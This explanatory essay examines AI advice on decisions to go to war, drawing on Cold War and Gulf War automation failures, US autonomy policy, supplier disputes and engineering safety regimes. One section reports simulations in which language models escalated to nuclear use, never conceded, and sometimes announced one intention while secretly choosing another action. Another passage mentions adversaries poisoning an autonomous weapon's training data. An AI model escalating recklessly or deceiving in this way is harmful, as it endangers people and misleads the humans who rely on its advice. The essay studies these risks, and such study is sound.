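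That advice would not have saved Flight 655, since the people aboard the Vincennes were fully involved and their computer was right. The Patriot crews needed more reason to doubt the machine, while the Vincennes crew needed to look at it again. A general instruction to trust the computer more, or to trust it less, would have helped in one case and hurt in the other. The crews in both cases needed practice with realistic peacetime traffic and a quick way to check what they believed against the raw data.

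### Rules for firing without asking

Governments, as well as captains and engineers, have shaped such decisions. US forces work under standing rules of engagement, which apply before any war has begun. The unclassified part of the 2005 version lets a commander defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent use of force. Senior leaders keep the power to declare a foreign force hostile, which allows units to attack it on sight.

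The rules therefore distinguish between protecting a ship and starting a campaign, and they let a junior officer protect the ship without consulting Washington. A designer could build the same distinction into an automated defence by letting it stop incoming weapons but not strike the base that launched them. Judging hostile intent would be harder to automate. An officer judges it from course, speed, radio replies and recent events, and the Vincennes crew got it wrong even with all of this information.

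The United States has separate rules for approving cyber operations. A 2012 directive by President Barack Obama, which Edward Snowden later leaked, required presidential approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018, President Donald Trump replaced it with a classified memorandum that allowed him to delegate more of these decisions to the defense secretary. Congress also gave advance support that year for proportionate responses to cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

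These texts delegate authority to people, and the public does not know whether any of them allows a machine to strike back on its own. Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that might do so. He worried that an attacker could route an attack through computers in an innocent country, and that the response would then hit that country. Nobody has confirmed that the program was ever able to strike back on its own.

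Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main American rule on autonomous weapons. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve certain systems before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

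The 2023 version was still department policy in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in published terms of its Pentagon contract. The department can change the directive without a vote, but a law passed in 2023 requires it to tell Congress when it does.

The directive's exceptions matter more here than its general rule. It exempts from senior review many supervised systems that defend staffed ships and bases against sudden attack. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover software that disables a neighbour's military servers. It also does not cover a program that only advises a leader, which is not a weapon.

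### Deeks on wars begun by mistake

Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar and former White House lawyer, describes three scenarios of machine error. Each involves armed underwater vehicles that patrol for long periods and may fire missiles in self-defence.

In the first, the vehicles malfunction and sink two foreign warships that are passing lawfully through the country's coastal waters, mistaking their passage for an imminent attack. The cause might be poor training data, weak testing or excessive sensitivity to threats, and the developers may never find out which.

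In the second, a rival state has corrupted the data used to train the vehicles to recognise threats. The vehicles fire at a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers and at a naval centre, both belonging to a third country. That country has strong reasons to retaliate against a state that did not mean to attack it.

In the third scenario, one state's vehicles approach another's and use sonar to examine them. The second group jams the sonar, as it was trained to do. The first group treats jamming as hostile and fires warning shots. The second treats any shot in its direction as an attack and sinks the vehicles that fired. There is no malfunction or sabotage, and each step follows from rules that somebody may have thought sensible when testing one system alone.

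The law on such errors is unsettled. On a strict reading of the UN Charter, a state that uses force when no attack exists has broken the law, however careful it was. Deeks tentatively favours a standard of good faith and objective reasonableness, under which the state must honestly believe that force is necessary, and a reasonable state with the same information at the time could have believed the same. She finds some support in the Vincennes case, in which the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for a mistake about an attack, and several other governments seemed to agree.

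For an autonomous system, much of this judgement has to happen before deployment. Deeks expects a reasonable state to use enough good data, test the system in realistic conditions and review whether the weapon can comply with the law of war. She would also want a very high level of confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against an opposing AI system. If governments think reasonableness doesn't demand these additions, she proposes a stricter standard of "abundance of caution" that would include them.

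Under the reasonableness standard, the state in the first scenario might escape responsibility if it could prove it had taken proper care, though it might still owe compensation. In the second, responsibility depends partly on whether testing should have revealed the corrupted data. In the third, Deeks thinks both states probably acted unreasonably, because they should have foreseen the encounter given how many countries are developing underwater vehicles.

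Her standard gives lawyers and engineers a goal, but it is less useful in a crisis, because the injured state must decide how to respond within hours and an investigation of the software could take months. Deeks wants the state at fault to contact its victim immediately and perhaps share technical evidence. A navy would be reluctant to do so, since that evidence might also reveal how to defeat the weapon. In a brief that Erskine published, Deeks adds that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine error, and that states should hesitate to deploy systems less accurate than people.

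### Starting a war or fighting one

Among these cases, only RYAN was meant to help leaders judge whether a war was coming. That makes it a precedent for decision-support systems, although nobody has shown how much the Politburo relied on it. Perimeter was meant for use after a nuclear war had begun. It is still relevant to automated self-defence because its designers had to decide what evidence the system needed before it could act in the leaders' absence. They reportedly required it to detect explosions rather than rely on a prediction of attack.

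The Patriot losses concern the conduct of war, since the invasion was under way and the victims were on the same side. A similar error rate would be even more worrying in peacetime, when almost every aircraft near a border is harmless, because most engagements would be mistakes.

The Vincennes case is harder to classify because the United States and Iran had fought at sea that April but were not in a declared war. The US government defended the shoot-down to the Security Council as part of its self-defence. The case is therefore a precedent for mistakenly resorting to force as well as for misusing a weapon. The shoot-down did not lead to a wider war. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks later, and some historians think the shoot-down helped persuade Iran's leaders that the United States was about to enter that war openly.

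A year before, an Iraqi jet had fired two missiles at another American ship, USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had not switched the ship's close-in gun to automatic. Iraq called the attack a mistake and apologised, and President Ronald Reagan chose not to retaliate. In Deeks's third scenario, one state's vehicles would have sunk the other state's vehicles before either government knew anything had gone wrong.

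## How does today's AI differ from earlier military computers?

Earlier computers that warned of missiles and guided air defences followed instructions written by programmers. Engineers could trace the wrong numbers behind the false alarms of June 1980 to a single chip because they knew what each part was supposed to do. After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, investigators could examine the rules that had classified the jet as a missile. Much of today's AI contains no such rules to examine, which changes how it fails and how people can check it.

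### Written rules and learned ones

An older warning program might report preparations for war when more than 40 military trains cross a border region in one night. A programmer chose the number 40, an officer can ask why, and the program always gives the same answer for the same count.

A machine-learning model starts without a threshold. Its developers give it records of past nights, each labelled as peaceful or as the eve of an attack, and the model produces a guess for each. A formula called a loss function measures how wrong the guesses are, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. After many rounds its answers may be very good, but the reason for any one answer is spread across all of these numbers, which can run into the billions in a large model.

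People still make choices in this process, such as how heavily to penalise a missed attack. As an invented example, suppose that the records cover 10,000 nights, ten of them followed by an attack. A model that always predicted peace would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss every attack. The developers might therefore count a false alarm as one point of loss and a missed attack as *c* points. Always predicting peace would then give a loss of 10*c* points, and always predicting an attack would give a loss of 9,990. Predicting peace every night would give the smaller loss if *c* were 100 (1,000 points) but the larger loss if *c* were 2,000 (20,000 points). A useful model would have a smaller loss than either, but the choice of *c* would still make it quicker or slower to raise an alarm. A leader who saw only its forecast would not know which effect the choice had, and anyone who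 saw only RYAN's monthly score had the same problem.

Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, write one word at a time. They calculate how likely each possible next word is and usually pick one at random according to those odds. The same question can therefore produce different answers, whereas NORAD's computers did that only when something had broken.

Written rules are not always safer than learned models. Patriot's rules could be inspected, but they were still wrong for Iraq. A learned model may also recognise a pattern, such as sunlight on clouds, that no programmer could describe in advance. But when a learned model makes a mistake, engineers usually cannot find the cause by reading the program.

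### Three kinds of complexity

Assaad and Williams identify three kinds of complexity that AI adds to decisions about war, and explain them using their imagined war-room system. Some of the system's models monitor sensors, others search documents, and a third group suggests strategies.

Assaad and Williams call one kind of complexity interactive and nonlinear. The parts of the system depend on one another, so an error can spread and may have effects out of proportion to its size. In the imagined system, the threat analysis goes both to the leader and to the models that suggest strategies. Suppose a sensor model misclassifies holiday traffic as mobilisation. The leader sees a higher threat and a recommendation to act, which seem to support each other although both come from the same mistake. Meanwhile, the model trained on peacetime data may place the adversary's forces where they would be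 in an ordinary week. Assaad and Williams warn that such errors could lead to force that is both unnecessary and ineffective.

Older systems such as NORAD's also had interacting parts, but some parts of AI systems come from civilian sources, and their history may be poorly documented. Technology companies often pay workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines to label training data, and those workers may know little about the places or situations in the data. Assaad and Williams cite Lavender, a program Israel has used since 2023 to identify targets in Gaza, as evidence that armed forces use data labelled for civilian purposes.

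Software complexity is their term for the difficulty of knowing how a learned model reaches its output. The leader's staff may be unable to tell whether a surprising output is a mistake or a discovery. The unpredictability has limits, since a program built to rank options cannot fire a missile. Those limits are more reassuring for a weapon than for a program that advises leaders, because a ranking can do harm even when the program does only what it was built to do.

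This uncertainty can lead people to trust a system too much or too little. People who assume the system is always right stop looking for errors, and people who cannot see how it works may ignore it when it is right. Engineers try to match users' trust to a system's reliability, but nobody can measure that reliability in advance for a decision to go to war.

The third kind, dynamic complexity, comes from speed and scale. The imagined system receives some data within seconds and other data only after people have written, translated or forwarded them, so its recommendation may combine information from different times. For example, it might match a noon satellite image of tanks near the border with a report from the previous evening that negotiations had failed, while the news that talks had resumed at ten had not yet been translated. Training data also go out of date when governments or alliances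 change.

When a supplier replaces a language model, an officer who has learned where the old one tends to go wrong may have to start again. NORAD had nearly the opposite problem, because it was stuck with old computers that could not meet its needs. The slow pace of change at least gave its officers time to learn how their system behaved.

Opacity is the clearest difference between today's AI and earlier military computers. Cold War systems already had problems with interacting parts, late data and outdated assumptions, and AI makes these worse mainly by adding more parts and data sources. Assaad and Williams analyse a hypothetical system, so they can show how it might fail but not how often.

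### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments can give some idea of how language models respond to a crisis, though the early ones are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early in the game. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally produced a violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

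Max Lamparth and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of how language models and people respond to an international crisis. They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate teams of players in the same crisis. The models and the experts agreed on many points, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario considerably affected the models' answers.

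Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went like this:

1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own abilities.
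2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match.
4. Both actions took effect together. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made it more severe, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

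| Model | Games reaching tactical nuclear use or higher | Games reaching a threat of strategic attack or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in all-out war, but in both it had chosen a lesser action that a simulated accident raised to the maximum. The last column doesn't show this difference, so GPT-5.2 looks the most reckless there.

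GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a time limit, mostly by escalating sharply. Payne infers that a model that seems restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. He also acknowledges that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may explain part of the change.

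No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne concludes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons was no obstacle for these models. The game's rules weaken this conclusion. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Some instructions also told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. A model that refused to concede may have been responding sensibly to rules that rewarded escalation. People might have played the same way, but Payne's tournament had no human players. He also notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

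*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) used a much simpler format and found much less nuclear use. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country involved and adding sentences, then put each prompt to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

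Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its responses. Threats were more common, and threats and use together made up between 8 per cent of responses for Baidu's ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. The gap between this study and Payne's suggests that the results depend heavily on the set-up, since a model answering one question has no opponent to beat and no lost territory to recover.

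The models often changed their answers when given the same crisis prompt again, which may be the most important result for a government seeking advice. All five answers to a prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five answers agreed | Answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options |
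|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Consistency doesn't make a model cautious. Gemini gave the steadiest answers in the crisis scenarios and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

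An AI model's inconsistency could distort the advice a leader receives. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An official who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of getting that recommendation, while one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting it at least once. Staff who wanted support for a threat could keep asking and show the leader only the answer they liked. Officials can also choose a human adviser who agrees with them, but their colleagues can usually see them do it.

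The country in the scenario mattered more than the wording. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited those doctrines. Sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic strike significantly increased nuclear recommendations from three of the eight models. Wording can also reduce such recommendations. In results that Jensen and colleagues cite from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

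The multiple-choice format also restricted the models' answers. In a smaller test, the researchers added "None of the above", and the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis responses and 14 of 24 arms control responses. All 14 of those arms control responses proposed cooperating on certain conditions, but the original options were only to cooperate or refuse. The study also has no expert answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether a panel of generals would have been more consistent.

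Developers have already replaced all three models in Payne's tournament and at least six of the eight in the benchmark. The newer models may be more cautious or more aggressive, and researchers would have to test them to find out. The simulations also leave out the human leader. They show what a model recommends, or what it does when it is in charge, but a decision-support system affects a war only if somebody believes its advice.

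### Who would believe the machine?

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, ran a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. This type of survey randomly varies several features of an imaginary product to find out which ones affect people's choices. In this case, the product was AI for strategic decisions during a crisis. Lushenko found that the officers' trust depended on a combination of the AI's technical features, how commanders would use it and how it would be overseen.

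This is encouraging, because officers who distinguish between systems are less likely to accept whatever a computer recommends. But the survey measured what officers said about imaginary systems when they had time to think, and the Patriot crews of 2003 might also have given careful answers under those conditions.

A study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, published in 2024, came closer to observing behaviour. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, offered some of them advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and recorded whether they changed their answers. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among people who knew the most.

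If the same pattern holds in governments, a short training course could make the problem worse by giving officials enough knowledge to feel confident but not enough to notice errors. However, the participants were members of the public who did a simple task and faced no consequences for mistakes. A minister considering war has more reason both to be careful and to want somebody else's answer.

Language models may encourage deference in a way that older displays did not. A NORAD screen showed a number of missiles, whereas a language model can discuss objections, express doubt and appear to reconsider. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake this for deliberation and become more willing to follow the advice or to blame it afterwards. In their view, a model that predicts the next word never seeks the truth, even when its answer is correct. That claim is rather sweeping, since a prediction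 can rest on good evidence and people can measure how often it is right, though a leader can't judge its accuracy from how thoughtful it sounds.

### What could AI advice improve?

The case for AI advice begins with the poor decisions people make without it. In *Ethics, Security, and the War Machine* (2020), the philosopher Ned Dobos describes psychological and moral reasons why leaders overestimate how quickly and easily they will win. Experts make the same kind of mistake about other countries. In February 2022, many Russian and Western analysts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly.

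Commanders also rely heavily on intuition. For a 2022 study, Søren Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers and found that professional judgement, discretion and intuition guided their key planning decisions. Intuition lets an experienced officer recognise what matters in a confusing situation without analysing every detail. It also depends on mental shortcuts, such as giving too much weight to vivid information or looking for evidence that confirms an existing belief. Software could search for evidence against the favoured plan, or remind staff of options they had dropped too early.

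The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who disagreed about the value of intuition, concluded in 2009 that it becomes reliable when the environment is regular enough to learn from and people get practice with feedback. A firefighter may see hundreds of fires, but few generals advise on more than a handful of decisions to go to war. Their lack of practice strengthens the argument for giving them help from AI, but a model that learns from data also has few comparable cases to learn from. The model is therefore likely to be more useful for spotting gaps in a plan than for estimating the chance that the war will succeed.

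Holmes and Wheeler hope that AI could help leaders recognise an adversary's fear if its analysis of data is combined with human empathy. They want to prevent what political scientists call a spiral, in which each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for preparations to attack. During Able Archer in 1983, American officers had little guidance on recognising Soviet fear, and a system that suggested the Soviets might be afraid could have been useful.

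Payne's transcripts give this idea some support. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations, and de-escalated. In another, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then escalated massively, on the grounds that backing down would look weak. A leader who received only the description might have used it better than the model did. But someone could also use an accurate account of the other side's fear to exploit that fear.

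In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) accepts that people have a dismal record in decisions on war and that software has no grudges, but he doubts that software would improve those decisions. The just war tradition requires a reasonable prospect of success, and before a computer could estimate that probability, someone would have to decide what success means. For Ukraine, it might mean recovering Crimea, recovering all the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each would have a different probability.

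Renic thinks AI would draw attention away from this choice and towards whatever is easiest to measure. American leaders in Vietnam counted enemy dead and underestimated their opponents' will to continue. In Libya in 2011, a computer could have correctly predicted that NATO and its local allies would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's government. The country then collapsed politically, which the military forecast would not have covered.

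Both failures happened without AI, so they are examples of a bad habit that AI might strengthen, not of harm it has caused. A government could also use the software to counter this habit by asking it what might happen in the five years after a victory, but officials would have to choose to ask.

A related worry is action bias, the tendency to act when doing nothing would be wiser. Renic gives the example of a goalkeeper who dives for a penalty when standing still might work better. A system that ranks ways of using force may encourage its users to pick one. He cites a report that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender proposed, mainly to check that the target was male. A cabinet would take longer to decide on war, but a list of military options could still narrow its discussion if nobody had set up the software to include diplomacy or waiting.

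Renic concludes that governments should deliberately keep some inefficiency in the decision process so that people have time to weigh legal, political and moral questions. This conflicts with speed, the main reason for buying AI systems. It conflicts less with the aim of better reasoning, because staff could use AI to prepare a decision sooner and use the time saved to debate it.

Deterrence is a further complication because it depends on what the other side believes a leader will do. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, since people then have less power to hold back. A government might therefore make its threats more credible in a crisis by seeming to have less control, but also make an accident harder to stop.

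### Who owns the model?

Private companies also helped build the first nuclear weapons. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, Washington, during the Second World War. But the US government commissioned the work, owned the plant and kept the product, and DuPont could not sell a version to the public.

The leading AI models began as commercial products, and their makers decide how to train them, who may use them and when to replace them. Erskine and Miller describe how quickly the companies' rules on military work have changed. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on developing weapons. That December it partnered with the defence company Anduril to work on air defence and on helping military and intelligence operators make decisions faster.

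Meta's public terms prohibited military uses of its Llama models, but in November 2024 the company made them available to US defence agencies through partners. One partner, Scale AI, adapted Llama 3, which Meta had also released to the public, into Defense Llama. Scale AI advertised Defense Llama for planning military or intelligence operations and understanding an adversary's weaknesses, which is similar to the advice a government would want before a war.

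Training a model for public use can affect its military advice in ways that the buyer cannot examine. Companies commonly refine a model by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kinds of answers they prefer. Payne suspects that this process explains GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, and perhaps its tendency to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets. He cannot prove it without OpenAI's training records. If he is right, choices a company made for ordinary customers influenced how its model handled a simulated nuclear crisis. A defence ministry might want more restraint or less, but it would first need to know how the model already behaved.

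Erskine and Miller argue that dependence on these suppliers begins to challenge the state's monopoly on the legitimate use of force. The challenge is limited because a supplier cannot order an attack, but it can withdraw a service, forbid a use or change a model's behaviour in an update. Suppliers and the military have also grown closer in other ways. In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels.

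A dispute in early 2026 showed that the government also has power over the companies that supply AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

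A supplier's refusal can act as a check that nuclear programmes lacked, since DuPont had no say in where the bombs fell. The check is fragile because the government can turn to a competitor, and voters have no control over what the company refuses. Switching suppliers also takes time, and Bloomberg reported in June that the Maven system at US Central Command still included Claude months after the president's order. Neither of the restrictions in dispute would have prevented an official from asking the model whether to start a war.

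## Can engineering rules make AI advice on war safe?

A supplier's terms of use limit what a customer may do with an AI model, but they don't make its advice reliable. Engineers have long experience of making dangerous military machines safer, and Assaad and Williams want governments to draw on it for AI. They follow the engineer Nancy Leveson in defining safety as freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes. Traditionally, engineers work out what harm a system could do and take measures against it before anyone may use the system.

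### A numerical limit on accidental explosions

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of its arming steps on the way down. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium but did not cause a nuclear explosion.

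Two months after Thule, Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set limits that new weapons had to meet:

| Situation | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion of a nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime |
| An accident such as a fire or crash | 1 in a million of a nuclear detonation per accident |
| The conventional explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT |

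The first two limits apply before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it to fire.

Nobody could prove such figures by crashing bombers, so in the 1970s Sandia's engineers made safety depend on a few simple parts. They put the electrical components needed for a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray current, and let power in only through two switches called strong links. Typically, one strong link responds only to a long pattern of pulses that a fire or lightning is very unlikely to produce, and the other responds only to the conditions of a real flight. Other parts, called weak links, break early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong links can fail.

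This design makes the numbers easier to reach. If each strong link fails in one accident in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both will fail in one accident in a million. A laboratory can check the one-in-1,000 rate by burning, crushing and shocking thousands of switches.

The first bomb with the full set of features entered service in 1977, but in 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that only about half the stockpile had them. No weapon with or without these features has detonated by accident with a nuclear yield, so the record alone can't show how much they reduced the risk.

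Walske's limits, like the coded locks, covered only detonation without a valid signal, so the method suits automated self-defence better than AI advice on war. Engineers could put a simple barrier between an AI system and its weapons, such as a switch that prevents firing unless a separate sensor detects an incoming missile. They could test the switch without understanding the AI.

### SUBSAFE

The submarine USS Thresher sank off Cape Cod during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. US Navy investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably burst, that seawater had then caused electrical faults which shut down the reactor, and that ice had blocked the compressed air the crew needed to surface. During the submarine's last shipyard stay, workers had tested 145 joints with ultrasound and found 14 per cent below standard. The Navy had not required them to test the rest.

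Some later analysts believe that an electrical failure came before any flooding. The Navy's remedy, a programme called SUBSAFE that began that December, did not depend on knowing which came first. It covers everything that keeps water out of a submarine or lets the crew bring it back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with the reactor, the weapons and fire. Leveson, who describes SUBSAFE in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), thinks this narrow focus is one reason for its success.

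Within that scope, shipyards must supply "objective quality evidence", the Navy's term for a record of a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can verify. If the record for a weld is missing, the Navy treats the weld as unproven, even if the welder has a good reputation. When workers open a certified system for repairs, they must document the work and prove the system again before the submarine can return to unrestricted use.

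SUBSAFE also divides authority. One manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule, a separate technical authority sets the requirements, and a safety office checks that everyone has met them. The manager cannot waive a requirement to save time. Outside auditors inspect the submarines and the organisations that build and repair them.

The Navy has never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification. It lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and has lost only one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not been certified. This record is impressive, but better designs and training must deserve some of the credit. Most of the earlier losses were much older types of boat, and Thresher and Scorpion are the only American nuclear submarines ever to sink at sea.

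Relying on documents also has a weakness, because they can be falsified. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty in 2021 to falsifying strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. She had done it for about three decades without being caught by the audits, until a colleague noticed altered records in 2017.

The rule about reopened systems would be useful for AI. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that, without strong governance, an AI system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later. It recommends documentation that lets outsiders trace the training data and algorithms, and procedures that require people to review the system's recommendations. It also says that rigid controls could slow improvements. If every update to a language model cancelled its certificate, a defence ministry would have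 to keep using an old model, pay for constant retesting or break its own rule.

Inspectors know how thick a hull must be to survive at a given depth, but nobody has an equivalent measure for good advice about going to war. A complete file on an AI model could therefore show that its makers had followed every procedure without showing that its advice was sound.

### Software for a war that might happen once

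Computer scientists argued publicly about this kind of problem in the 1980s. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless, and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop it. Computers would have to find thousands of warheads among decoys, assign weapons to them and check the results, all within minutes. A Pentagon panel estimated that the software might need six to ten million lines of code.

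David Parnas, a prominent software engineer who had advised the US Navy, joined a Pentagon panel on computing for the project in 1985 and resigned within weeks. He had no objection to defence work in general. He set out his reasons in a group of short essays published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), and his argument went roughly like this:

1. Engineers can test a bridge at a few loads and infer how it will behave at the loads in between. Software lacks this continuity, because a tiny change in the input can send a program down a completely different path.
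2. A large program has far too many possible paths for anyone to test them all or to prove mathematically that they are correct.
3. Large programs therefore become reliable through use, as people run them in real conditions, find the errors and correct them.
4. A missile defence would meet real conditions only in a nuclear war, against weapons and tricks that its designers could not fully know in advance. The war would be over before programmers could correct anything.

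Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody could have good reason to trust it beforehand. A country that did not trust its defence would still need its nuclear missiles, so the defence would not serve Reagan's purpose.

Supporters of the project had two main replies. The first came from a Pentagon advisory group under the computer scientist Danny Cohen. In late 1985 the group agreed that contractors had paid too little attention to software, but it thought a better design could solve the problem. If many battle stations worked almost independently, engineers could test one at a time, and an error in one would not disable the others. Parnas answered that the stations would still have to cooperate and that nobody could test their cooperation in a real attack.

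Solomon Buchsbaum, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, compared the project to the American telephone network, a huge computerised system that kept working when parts of it failed. But the telephone network had grown through decades of daily use, which is how Parnas said software becomes reliable. It was also less robust than it looked. On 15 January 1990, an error in the fault-recovery code of a recent software update made AT&T's switches knock each other out of service, and about half the calls on its long-distance network failed over nine hours.

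The Gulf War tested missile defence software on a small scale. The Patriot system counted time in tenths of a second, a fraction that its computer could not store exactly. Each count was off by about a ten-millionth of a second, which added up to a third of a second after 100 hours of continuous operation. An Iraqi Scud missile travels more than 500 metres in that time. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for over 100 hours searched the wrong part of the sky for a Scud, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. Israeli users had noticed the problem two weeks earlier, but the corrected software did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

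Parnas's argument was strong, but it applies best to systems that are rarely used in real conditions. Israel's Iron Dome has fired at thousands of short-range rockets since 2011, and its operators have been able to learn from each attack. People could similarly come to trust an automated cyber defence that deals with intrusions every day, at least against ordinary ones.

Rebecca Slayton, a historian of science and technology, traces the dispute back to the 1950s in *Arguments That Count* (2013), which Assaad and Williams cite. She asks why governments listened to some experts on missile defence more than others. Physicists could calculate how bright a laser had to be or how many decoys would overwhelm a radar, and officials knew how to use those numbers. In the debates of the late 1960s, computer experts who doubted the software could cite little beyond their own experience of projects that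 had gone wrong. By 1985, software engineering had become a recognised field with principles that Parnas could cite, and his warning received much more attention. Even then, the complexity of software was hard to quantify, which made it easy to treat as a management problem that money and effort would solve.

Leaders may have weeks to question an AI adviser's recommendation, which is an advantage over Reagan's missile shield. But the advice is harder to judge afterward. Officers would know which warheads had got through the shield, while a government that has gone to war still doesn't know what would have happened if it had stayed out.

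### How many tests would be enough?

Part of Parnas's point can be put into numbers. Suppose that a government wants to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, and that the system never fails during testing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The government needs enough trials to make that probability 5 per cent or less when *p* is one in a million:

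(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure rate of one in a million, it requires about three million trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the number to about 4.7 million.

The Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on armed conflict, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. It counts only wars with at least 1,000 deaths in battle. At that rate, this is how long the world would take to produce enough wars for the test:

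| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Years needed to produce that many wars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 604 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 6 million |

Even if a system had advised on all 95 wars without error, the government could conclude only that its failure rate was probably below about 3 per cent.

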